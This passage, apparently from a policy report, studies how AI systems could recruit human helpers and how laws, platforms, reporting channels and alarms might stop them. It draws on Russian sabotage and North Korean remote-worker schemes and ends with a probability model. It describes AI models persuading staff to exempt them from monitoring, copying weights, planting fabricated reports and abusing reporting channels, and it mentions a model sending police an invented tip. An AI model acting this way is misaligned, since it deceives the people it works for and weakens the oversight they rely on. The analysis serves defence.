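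In April 2024, for example, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used open-source JavaScript projects, disclosed that its council had received similar emails under different names. The senders asked to become maintainers of a popular project, though they had done little work on it. The council gave them no access, noticed the same pattern at two projects outside the foundation, and alerted those projects' leaders and the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The foundation then helped publish a list of warning signs for all maintainers. The senders were presumably human, but the same procedure would work against an AI. It succeeded because the council saw several messages together, believed they mattered and knew whom to tell.

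### An engineer who suspects a colleague

Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI laboratory notices that a colleague has exempted the same group of agents from monitoring three times, and that his written reasons repeated the model's words each time. She has no proof that he is acting for the model.

An employee can tell a manager, use an internal channel or go to California's attorney general. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let certain employees report anonymously inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and inform its board every quarter.

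An employee's protection depends on her job and on what she reports. Any employee may report a breach of the law. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear whether this definition covers only a few safety specialists or also, for example, everyone who works on information security.

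The risk must also be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gets an engineer to switch off its monitoring may well be evading control, but three skipped checks are weak evidence of a risk that large.

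Another part of the law fits her case better. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the company knew of such an incident and did not report it, any employee could report that failure. But if the model persuaded the colleague with honest arguments, the company could say there was no deception.

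According to the Institute for Law & AI, the engineer needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If her suspicion turns out to be weak and someone works out who she is, she may have no claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel properly. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though she could also sue for damages.

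Her report could stall even if everyone treats her well. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, and the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make them change anything. The company's own security team could act fastest, if the suspected model cannot read the report. She can make the team's work easier and avoid accusing an innocent man by reporting the three exemptions instead of her theory about his motives.

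### What the other laws would add

None of the American texts names an AI's recruitment of people as a subject for reports. The EU's rules come closer.

| Law | Status | Are contractors protected? | Nearest match to AI recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force | no | evading control; deceiving the developer to weaken monitoring |
| Illinois, SB 315 | from 1 January 2027 | not mentioned | the same |
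| New York, RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | only under general labour law | the same, but only for incident reports |
| EU, AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | in force | yes | harmful manipulation; poorly managed risk of losing control |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | bill, in committee in mid-2026 | yes | failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

The Illinois law largely follows California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that covered employees may also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a breach of the act. It defines the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only once the theft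 has led to death or injury. If an engineer copied the weights for an AI, the copying would therefore not be a critical safety incident until someone was hurt, although it could still count as a catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature dropped the whistleblower section from earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general whistleblower law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers former employees and many independent contractors, so the omission matters less than it seems. New York also protects reports of danger to public health or safety, even danger to a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A contractor who tests models is therefore better protected in New York than in California, where legislators removed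 contractors from SB 53 by amendment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The gap in California is serious because laboratories often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer's case would fit if she warned the company and it did nothing. The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let "a person" acquire advanced AI. "A person" would include a recruited colleague who copied the weights, but perhaps not a model that copied itself, since the law does not treat an AI as a person. Someone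 who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the committee responsible for the bill to support it. PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill in committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

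The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This could include an AI that talks someone into a dangerous favour. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people with a professional connection to a model's developer can report anonymously in any official EU language. The report must concern a breach by a company, so an employee may have to explain what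 the developer did wrong as well as what the model did.

### What the laboratories promise their staff

Companies have sometimes used contracts to keep staff quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

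OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. It offers staff a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in mid-2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. California and Illinois now require large developers to have an internal reporting channel and to tell covered staff their rights. Neither state requires developers to publish their policies, so outsiders still have difficulty comparing them.

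A published policy doesn't show how a company treats people who use it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to the objection and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this difficulty alone discourages the staff who remain.

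A laboratory's policy should say that it is worth reporting when a model asks for secrecy, a personal favour or an exemption from a check, even if nobody has broken a rule. An employee could then report an odd conversation on the day it happened, without accusing a colleague or the laboratory of anything. The laboratory would lose little if most of these reports came to nothing.

### A courier with an odd task

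Suppose a courier in Chicago accepts a $25 job to photograph the loading bay of a data centre and note when the guards change shift. On the way, he starts to wonder who wants the information.

The hiring platform is the best place for a worker to report a job, since it holds the client's messages, payment details and other jobs. But a moderator who sees one complaint about one cheap job may only close the client's account. The client can then open another, and the worker it hired to photograph a front gate hears nothing.

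The police can investigate, but the courier has no crime to describe. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports online. It received 859,532 complaints in 2024, so a report with no loss and no suspect would probably have to wait.

From January, a person approached by an AI could also use a state form, because Illinois and New York must each give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. He would have to explain on the form why the incident qualifies, which is hard to do if he doesn't know that an AI is involved. Both states must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public (Illinois General Assembly and New York State Senate, 2026).

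Whistleblower laws would do little to help a hired worker, because they mainly stop employers from punishing staff, and he is more worried about losing his pay and getting a bad rating. The federal bill defines "employer" so broadly that it might cover a client who pays him, but if an AI without a sponsor hired him, he would have no company to sue.

A platform could put a "this job seems wrong" button in every job, save the messages when a worker presses it, and pay the worker from the client's deposit if a reviewer agrees that stopping was reasonable. It could then check the client's other jobs, warn the workers who took them, and send other platforms a description of the task without anyone's name. Sharing the description matters most when an AI has split its errands between several sites.

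### A maintainer and an official

A maintainer who receives a flattering message from a stranger can refuse the stranger's code, as the maintainer Mythos 5 approached did. To warn others, she can report the account to the site that hosts the project, tell the maintainers of related projects, and contact a national cybersecurity agency if she finds malicious code. But if the stranger only offers help and praise, she has only a suspicion to report. Most projects are also small and have no foundation to compare messages for them. If a few paid staff read a shared mailbox for all projects in a programming language, they could notice that the same newcomer had offered to help 10 projects.

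Officials with a security clearance have better reporting channels than those without one. American rules require cleared staff to report attempts to get classified information through elicitation, blackmail or enticement, "regardless of means", which would include an approach by an AI. A planning clerk has no such duty and may have no security office to call. If a friendly consultant she has met only online asks her to hurry a permit for a new data centre, she will probably take it for lobbying. Her employer could give her one address for reporting any request that comes with a gift, a threat or a plea for secrecy, and promise not to blame her for a false alarm.

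### How often people report

Organisations most often discover fraud by their own staff through tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report and found that tips exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. About half of the tips came from employees and roughly a third from customers and suppliers, so a channel that only staff can use would miss many tips.

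These figures don't apply directly to AI recruitment. They cover frauds that someone discovered and a certified examiner investigated, so they don't show how many went unreported. The typical fraud had also lasted a year, which gave colleagues time to notice missing money or a new car, whereas a courier's errand lasts an hour and takes nothing from his employer.

No reliable figure exists for how often people report an attempt to recruit them, because unreported attempts leave no record. Phishing exercises, in which companies send their own staff simulated scam emails, provide a rough substitute. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that 20% of people in such exercises reported the message, as did 11% of those who had clicked on it. If an AI approached five people and each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 67%, compared with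 23% at the 5% rate assumed earlier. But the employees in these exercises often had training and a button for reporting suspicious emails. Someone whom an AI has befriended for months is likely to be much slower to report it.

In 2020 a Russian man offered an employee of Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to install malicious software. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and he then recorded his meetings with the recruiter. The FBI arrested the man before he could do any damage. The employee trusted his employer, and the offer was plainly criminal, two advantages that most people hired by an AI would lack.

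### Why helpers stay silent

Many helpers see nothing worth reporting. Platforms can teach them a few warning signs, such as a client who always refuses to speak by phone or who wants a login instead of a finished job. Workers who look for these signs would also report some honest clients.

Other helpers know that something is wrong but want the money. A worker who reports a $25 job loses the $25 and perhaps later jobs from the same client. A money mule who keeps a tenth of every transfer can lose thousands of dollars by reporting.

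Someone persuaded to support a model may see reporting it as a betrayal, especially if she expects the company to delete it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released. A promise like this might make reporting easier for her, since the company could stop running the model without destroying it. She might also prefer to talk to someone outside the company if she thinks the company mistreats the model.

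A helper who has already done something wrong has reason to fear the police, but whether that fear is justified depends on what they knew.

### What a hired worker risks under criminal law

Under English law, a person is guilty of helping with a crime only if they knew its essential facts, as Krook explains with old cases. In one, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing about the poison, she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, who had been his innocent agent.

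Krook applies this to an AI that divides a terrorist attack into legal errands for innocent workers. One buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, a third rents storage space and a fourth gets tickets to a sporting event. In all five of his scenarios, the worker's liability depends on what they know. Courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge, such as when a worker suspects a crime and deliberately asks no questions.

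When the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. But he notes that the worker may also be the best witness. For example, the AI may have told the worker that it was departing from its owner's instructions, which would help investigators work out who was to blame.

He suggests that helpers are generally safe from prosecution if the planned crime never happens, unless they encouraged it. That is too reassuring for England and Wales, where the Serious Crime Act 2007 can make it an offence to assist a crime that nobody goes on to commit. Someone who knowingly rents a van for a robbery may therefore have committed an offence even if the robbers change their minds, so he needs a way to come forward that doesn't assume he is safe from prosecution.

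### Would strict liability deter helpers or silence them?

In his introduction and conclusion, Krook proposes strict liability (guilt without proof of intent or knowledge) for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge. His chapter on workers develops only a milder idea, a duty to take reasonable care. Under that duty, someone who accepted a huge transfer of money from an AI without asking questions would be negligent.

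Strict liability would probably deter few workers. If one errand in 1,000 serves a crime, the police trace 2% of the workers involved, and the fine is $5,000, the expected fine per errand is 10 cents, which is too little to make anyone spend 20 minutes researching a client. A much larger fine, or a few well-publicised convictions, might make workers more careful, but it would also drive honest people away from legitimate jobs.

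Strict liability would do more harm after the errand. Under the present rule, a courier who learns from the news what was in the box can go to the police with little to fear, because he didn't know at the time. Under strict liability, he would be confessing to an offence. His expected penalty would be $100 if he stayed silent (a 2% chance of paying $5,000), but he could owe the full $5,000 if he reported it, so the law would discourage the witness investigators most need from coming forward.

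The duty of care is a better idea because it punishes only people who ignored plain warnings. It would work best if the law counted a prompt report as evidence of reasonable care. Legislators who want strict liability could apply it to the platform or the account's owner, who can check clients more easily than a courier can.

### Amnesty and rewards

An amnesty helps people who have already done something wrong. British money-laundering law contains a limited version. A person who has handled criminal money can have a defence if they report it on their own initiative as soon as practicable and had a good reason for not reporting it earlier. A similar rule for AI recruitment could protect a helper who stops, saves the messages and comes forward before investigators contact them. It should exclude people who knowingly took part in violence.

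Experience with price-fixing suggests that offers of amnesty can work. After the US Department of Justice promised automatic immunity in 1993 to the first qualifying company to confess before an investigation began, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Those companies had lawyers who knew the rules, but a courier would need the platform to tell him about an amnesty, in plain words, when he begins to worry.

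Rewards appeal more to people who have done nothing wrong but otherwise have no reason to report. If a platform paid $1,000 for the first report that exposed a dangerous client, a worker who put his chance of winning at 5% could expect $50 on average, twice what a $25 errand pays. An AI would then run the risk that each helper might earn more by exposing it, and it could not reliably outbid a reward whose size it didn't know. The federal bill offers compensation for retaliation but no rewards.

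Rewards also attract false reports. People could post suspicious jobs themselves and collect the money for exposing them. America's Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. It received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A platform should pay only after confirming the facts, and only to workers whose identity it knows. Amnesty is cheaper and harder to abuse, so it makes sense to start with that.

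### Mistaken reports and planted ones

Honest mistakes would greatly outnumber true reports. Suppose a platform has 500,000 clients who each post 20 one-worker jobs, and five of these clients are AIs recruiting human helpers. If 5% of the workers on the AIs' jobs report them, and 0.05% of the workers on all other jobs mistakenly report theirs, reviewers will receive about five true reports and 5,000 mistaken ones.

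Comparing reports improves these odds. If the reports are independent, only about two dozen honest clients would attract two or more, along with one or two of the five AIs. Roughly one in 19 clients with multiple reports would be a recruiting AI, compared with about one in 2,600 clients with a single report. But the platform would miss most of the AIs if it ignored single reports. It could check a client's other jobs quickly after one report and investigate fully only after a second.

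An AI could also file reports itself. It might accuse an employee who is obstructing it, bury a true report under hundreds of invented ones, or prompt an investigation of an honest client. A Claude model has already sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip through a public form, and agents could send thousands more at almost no cost.

A platform can protect itself from fabricated reports by giving more weight to reports from workers the client hired. Platforms usually check workers' identities more strictly than clients', so an AI would find it harder to fake 10 hired workers than to create 10 email addresses. Police and laboratories can't apply this test to anonymous tips, but they shouldn't refuse such tips, because frightened people often need to stay anonymous. An anonymous tip can justify checking records, but not, by itself, suspending or arresting someone.

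An AI that controlled a laboratory employee's login could file an anonymous report through the laboratory's own channel. California and Illinois require monthly updates to whoever made the report, so the AI would learn how the investigation was going. The laboratory could reduce this risk by having an outside lawyer give the updates in person or by phone. The lawyer would know the employee's identity but keep it from the laboratory.

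## How the same defences fare against states that recruit strangers online

No AI is known to have built a workforce for its own ends, so defenders have to learn from recruiters that resemble such an AI. Russia and North Korea both find strangers online, hide their own identities and carry on after police arrest their helpers. Russia mostly hires people for single jobs, while North Korea needs people who will lend a name or an address for months.

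### Russian sabotage in Europe

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since passed much of their work to people it recruits online, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). Moscow denies this.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a list of known cases. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, vandalism and foiled bombings, and 172 people who took part. About 95% of these people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. The true number of incidents is probably higher. Of the 41 incidents added since the previous report, 29 were older cases, many of which became public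 only when an investigation ended. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but its authorities rarely identify the people responsible.

Recruiters use Telegram, TikTok and gaming communities to find people who need money, and recruits often bring in their friends. Eleven of the 172 were under 18, and 44 had criminal records. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, an account by the British research institute RUSI of an expert workshop held in Warsaw in November 2025, gives typical offers as a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for the most serious crimes. Recruiters often begin with a small, easy task and then raise the difficulty and the pay. An AI used much the same step-by-step method to get signatures in the petition experiments.

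Nobody knows how many recruits realised they were working for Russia. ICCT found clear pro-Kremlin views in 26 of the 172, and all but one of those 26 knew who the client was. Many of the others did not know, especially the youngest. Even the figure for convinced supporters may be too high. ICCT's examples of this type include the group that burned a warehouse in London in March 2024, but the court found that only the group's leader knew the purpose of the fire at the time.

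### The London warehouse fire

The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe how the recruitment worked. In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from Leicester, joined a Telegram channel of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. An account called Privet Bot offered him paid "missions". For the fire, Earl approached an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Kojo Mensah. Mensah recruited two more men, and one of them found a driver, whom the jury acquitted of knowing involvement. The warehouse was used to organise aid for Ukraine, but nobody below Earl knew that.

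Hardly any defence applied before this first task. A Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers had published at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 that invited people in Europe to contact Privet Bot. Anyone, including the police, could read them, but Earl could then move to encrypted chats, where no platform screened the offer. The only identity check in the process was on the helper. People who had posed as recruits on Telegram told RUSI's workshop that the recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport, did not verify it, and presented a list of tasks.

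Payment checks were little better. Russia's recruiters usually pay in cryptocurrency, and the recruits turn it into cash at exchange desks, many of which ask for few or no documents. For example, a Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland and travelled there from Denmark to cash it. Investigators usually identify a recruiter's wallet only after arresting a recruit, but in one case they traced payments of about $1,000 each to three saboteurs back to one broker's wallet. Identifying such a wallet after the first arrest may let investigators find the other recruits before they act.

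Police arrested Earl three weeks after the warehouse fire, when he was planning to burn a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair and to kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident. The arrests prevented the Mayfair attack. A report might have prevented the fire, because Ashton Evans, who had contacted Earl to buy cocaine, knew about it in advance. He told nobody in authority and later offered to help with the Mayfair attack. The judge said it had been his duty to report what he knew.

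According to a summary of the two institutes' 2025 report, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, the authorities foiled 21 (19%) of the 110 incidents known by then, and attackers carried out the other 89. That percentage is at best a rough guide, because some foiled plots remain secret and the list leaves out attacks that nobody has linked to Russia.

The defences worked best after the fire. Security cameras had filmed two of the men at the warehouse, and police recovered more than 56 gigabytes of data from Earl's phone, according to the UK Defence Journal. Within about four and a half months, all six offenders were in custody or under investigation. Earl received 23 years, 17 of them in custody, and Reeves received 12, according to KRDO, an American broadcaster. Mensah received 10 years. He said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but the court saw no evidence that he was ever paid.

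The court also treated the fire as connected to terrorism for all the arsonists, including those who had not known its purpose. The innocent agent principle did not protect them, because they knew they were committing arson. Criminal law can therefore deter people like Mensah. But the judge noted that no Russian had risked capture, and ICCT has recorded 12 further incidents since the summer of 2025.

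### North Korean remote workers

North Korean programmers, many of them in China and Russia, take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names and send their wages home. American employers often post a laptop to a new employee, so the programmer pays someone in the United States to receive it and keep it online, and controls it from abroad. Investigators call a home with several such machines a laptop farm.

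In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people over North Korean remote work schemes that affected more than 70 American companies. The FBI had also searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. Prosecutors say the group held the jobs from 2019 to 2025 and earned about $3 million (Otto, 2026). That is only about $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short.

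In an earlier and larger case, Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona from 2020 to 2023. The workers she helped got jobs at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Penalties vary widely. In December 2025 a Maryland man received 15 months for letting someone in China do the jobs he had obtained at 13 companies. An FBI official quoted by HSToday said such workers have sent hundreds of millions of dollars to North Korea.

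The North Korean schemes lasted for years, while Earl's ended within weeks of his first attack. Police respond to a warehouse fire the same night, but employers have little reason to look closely at a remote worker who meets deadlines. An AI that recruited someone to keep a computer running in a spare room would resemble the North Korean schemes much more than Earl's.

### Which hiring checks failed

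North Korean IT workers passed most checks by using a real person as cover. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by several governments, and a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explain how they do this and what might expose them.

| Check | How the workers pass it | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
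| Background check | a real person's identity, bought or stolen | one identity document used for several accounts |
| Video interview | a paid accomplice on camera | a face that does not match the ID; reluctance to join later calls |
| Papers shown in person | a local helper who attends | work history that differs between profiles |
| Location of the laptop | a paid host | a late change of delivery address; several accounts on one internet connection |
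| Salary payment | another person's bank account, for a fee | a bank account in a different name; a request for cryptocurrency |

Platform verification failed for the same reason. The Security Alliance, a group that tracks attacks on cryptocurrency firms, found that the workers recruit collaborators whose accounts have already passed the checks. Banks also missed warning signs. Prosecutors say one participant moved more than $320,000 through accounts opened under false names. The workers often get in through contract work, according to the FBI (2025), perhaps because it involves several firms and each can assume that another has vetted the worker.

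Stricter hiring checks have had some effect. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) cites an FBI advisory that the workers now pay Americans for a growing range of services, such as joining meetings on camera, giving fingerprints and taking drug tests. Each added check therefore makes the scheme more expensive and requires more cooperation from people who could expose it, but it also increases the demand for helpers. If the same happened with an AI, stricter identity checks would lead it to recruit more people, so platforms and employers would also need to watch for recruitment offers.

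### What exposed the workers

Some employers have caught an impostor soon after hiring one. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 hired a programmer who had passed a background check and four video interviews using a stolen identity and an altered photograph. He began loading malicious software onto the company's laptop when it reached him. Monitoring software raised an alarm, and security staff cut the machine off about 25 minutes later. He was easy to catch because he acted at once, and a worker who only did the job would not have set off that alarm.

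Comparing cases across employers can expose the more patient workers. The security company CrowdStrike found that since May 2026 some of them had used the same device, disguised as an ordinary webcam, in several jobs. A single employer would see only the webcam, but an investigator with data from several employers could connect the jobs. The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable, because the signs resemble normal remote work. It recommends several checks throughout employment and says that blunt filters would exclude qualified applicants.

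Employers may be reluctant to share what they find. Fisch, Junck and colleagues (2026), in *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, warn that a company tricked into hiring such a worker may face criminal liability as well as the cost of a data breach. Paying a North Korean can break sanctions law even if the employer didn't know the worker's nationality. To encourage companies to compare cases, a government could promise leniency to those that report promptly, much as an amnesty would encourage a hired helper to come forward.

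Discovery can also lead to extortion. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) describes workers who stole company data and demanded money for it. An employer that suspects a worker should therefore restrict their access before questioning them.

Police have raided laptop farms repeatedly, including nearly 30 across 16 states in 2025. CrowdStrike, which helped with the latest operation, expects it to have a limited, mostly local effect. Ten of the people charged in October are in China, where American police cannot arrest them.

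Investigators may do more damage to the scheme by going after the people who move its money. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each. That is more than the workers in the Ohio indictment allegedly earned from 70 companies. The two men could handle the pay of many workers, so losing them could disrupt the scheme more than losing one host. But sanctions don't put them in prison, and North Korea can look for replacements.

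### Cheap recruits make poor agents

Russia's recruits often did their jobs badly. In September 2024 a network run by the GRU, Russian military intelligence, sent two pairs of attackers against a Lithuanian maker of military equipment. The second pair failed to set the equipment alight. Because its recruits were unreliable, the network needed another helper, a Cuban it had sent to inspect the damage. North Korea has less trouble with quality because it gives its helpers tasks almost anyone can do, such as plugging in a laptop. The programmer abroad does the skilled work or passes it to a cheaper freelancer.

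Recruits who work for money and their recruiters have little loyalty to each other. Mensah and Reeves spent weeks chasing Earl for payment. The teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 received a used car instead of the promised €10,000. Recruits who have been cheated have good reason to expose the recruiter, but they would have to confess to a crime to do it, so they are the most likely to respond to an amnesty.

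According to the FBI advisory, North Korean workers have hired Americans to intimidate laptop hosts at home, but they also claim to be Chinese workers who need a temporary presence in the United States, or Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. A host may therefore believe that the arrangement is harmless. If someone explained what a laptop farm was, such a host would probably report being recruited sooner than an arsonist would.

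Recruits also talk, and about 90% of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. Reeves boasted to a close friend about working for Wagner and sent him pictures of Earl's drugs. Each extra person can be overheard, arrested or persuaded to cooperate.

This evidence comes from discovered operations, so it makes cheap recruits look worse than they are. A careful host who kept three laptops for a year and then stopped might never appear in a court record, and an AI would have reason to look for people like that.

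### What an AI would lack

A state can offer its helpers refuge from the police. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland, and ICCT reports that they had entered the country for the attack and went straight back to Belarus. An AI has no territory and could not promise such refuge, so people who understood the risk would have more reason to refuse its most serious jobs. The lack of refuge would not deter helpers who believed the job was lawful.

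An AI might also have no officers to do what its recruits cannot. North Korea, for instance, has a supervisor in Russia who makes sure that its programmers meet their earnings targets, according to the US Treasury. An AI without a sponsor would have to hire its first helper without anyone to open an account, carry cash or check on the work. The states' success against identity checks is therefore a poor guide to how an AI would do at that step. The comparison would be much closer once the AI had a few reliable helpers.

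Money is only a small difference between states and AIs here, because North Korea's scheme brings in its own money. An AI able to do a programmer's job could take the North Korean worker's place. It would still need someone to supply a name and a face and someone to host the laptop, but it could pay both from the salary. Remote work could provide the regular income that Mythos 5 would have needed to keep paid staff. Checks on remote hiring are therefore part of the defence against recruitment, even though the AI would be posing as a worker rather than a client.

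An AI may also be less able than a state to tolerate failure. Participants in RUSI's workshop pointed out that even a failed attack helps Russia, since it spreads fear and uses up police time. An AI that needs a storage unit rented and computers installed gains nothing from a failed attempt. If it needed ten jobs to succeed, and defenders had an independent 19% chance of stopping each one, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 12%. It could repeat a failed job, but each failure might alert someone. A defence that only hinders a state could therefore stop an AI whose plan depends on many steps and on secrecy.

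### What an AI would have instead

A human recruiter only has time for a limited number of people. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, describes a Cuban-born dance teacher who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. An AI could talk to thousands of people at once, in any language, and answer each within seconds. It could also guide every recruit through a task step by step, which might reduce the clumsiness that Russia has had to accept from its recruits.

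How many more helpers this would bring is uncertain. An AI could find far more people than Russia has if the main limit is recruiters' time. But if the limit is how few people will commit crimes for strangers, most of the extra conversations would end in refusals, and some would be reported. The channel that advertised Privet Bot had half a million subscribers, yet ICCT has identified only 172 perpetrators across Europe in four years. Many more may have gone undetected, but the figures suggest that willing and capable saboteurs are scarce. People willing to host a computer for a monthly fee are probably much easier to find.

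The threat of prison does not deter an AI and barely deters a recruiter who stays in Moscow. In both cases the law can deter only the helpers and sponsors within its reach, and only if they know about the penalty before they accept. RUSI recommends warning likely recruits that their handlers will treat them as expendable, and placing the warnings where recruits collect their money, such as at cryptocurrency cash desks. It also recommends rewarding people who report an approach. The same warnings would work for an AI's recruits, and nobody would need to establish who the client was.

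Arresting helpers could achieve more against an AI than against a state. British police could arrest everyone in London who worked for Privet Bot without reaching the people who ran the account. If investigators could trace a helper's messages or payments to the computers running an AI, they could switch it off. This advantage disappears if the AI has copies elsewhere or runs in a country that refuses to cooperate. Police who find a suspicious home computer should therefore preserve its connections and records before unplugging it, since those may lead to other copies.

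An AI, like a state's recruiters, can replace an email address or a wallet in moments. It would have more trouble replacing a home where a computer is already running, a bank account in a real person's name or a helper who has learned the job. Defenders in both the Russian and the North Korean cases made progress when they noticed the same home, account or helper in more than one place. Employers could, for example, compare the addresses they send laptops to and ask questions when one small flat receives equipment under six different names. That check would expose the person hosting the laptops whether the remote worker was someone in Pyongyang or an AI.

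## Estimating what the measures achieve together

Identity checks, screening, access limits and reports affect one another, so defenders can't judge a set of measures by adding up what each achieves alone. They can compare sets using a simple probability model. Nobody has measured the model's inputs for a recruiting AI, so the probabilities are illustrative and do not forecast what an AI would achieve.

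### Many attempts against one check

Let *S* be the chance that a single recruitment attempt succeeds. If *S* is 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>, which is above 0.9999. If defenders stopped 99% of attempts, so that *S* was 0.01, the AI would still have a 63% chance of recruiting at least one helper. Defenders would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts to keep that chance down to 10%.

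An AI could easily make 100 attempts, and human criminals already approach insiders in large numbers. SC Media's *Insider threat recruitment on the rise* describes a survey from around the end of 2021, in which 65% of executives and employees at large North American IT firms said criminals had asked them to help with a ransomware attack. The survey came from Hitachi ID, which sells security software and so benefits from alarming results, and it doesn't show how many people agreed. *Insiders Become Prime Targets for Cybercriminals* (Underhill, 2025) reports that criminals now recruit staff at banks, telecoms companies and technology firms, often for fairly small sums.

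### Adding alarms

Now let *a* be the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the whole operation. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability *S*.
- It fails and ends the operation, with probability (1 − *S*)*a*.
- It fails and nobody reacts, with probability (1 − *S*)(1 − *a*). The AI is back where it started and can try again.

If *P* is the chance of a success before an alarm, then *P* = *S* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *a*)*P*. Solving for *P* gives:

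*P* = *S* / (*S* + (1 − *S*)*a*)

When *S* is 0.1, *P* is 0.69 if *a* is 0.05 and 0.18 if *a* is 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so these figures hold however often the AI is willing to try. Without alarms, *P* is 1 for any *S* above zero, so a better check only delays the AI.

Blocking and alarms are about equally valuable once there are some alarms. Starting from *S* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.05, halving *S* lowers *P* from 0.69 to 0.51, and doubling *a* lowers it to 0.53. Defenders can therefore choose whichever is easier. If one failed approach in 20 now leads to action, raising that to one in 10 may be easier than making a check twice as strict.

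Alarms matter more when a plan needs several people. If an AI needs five helpers in a row, its chance of getting all five is *P*<sup>5</sup>, which is about 0.16 when *a* is 0.05 and about 0.0002 when *a* is 0.5.

### When the assumptions fail

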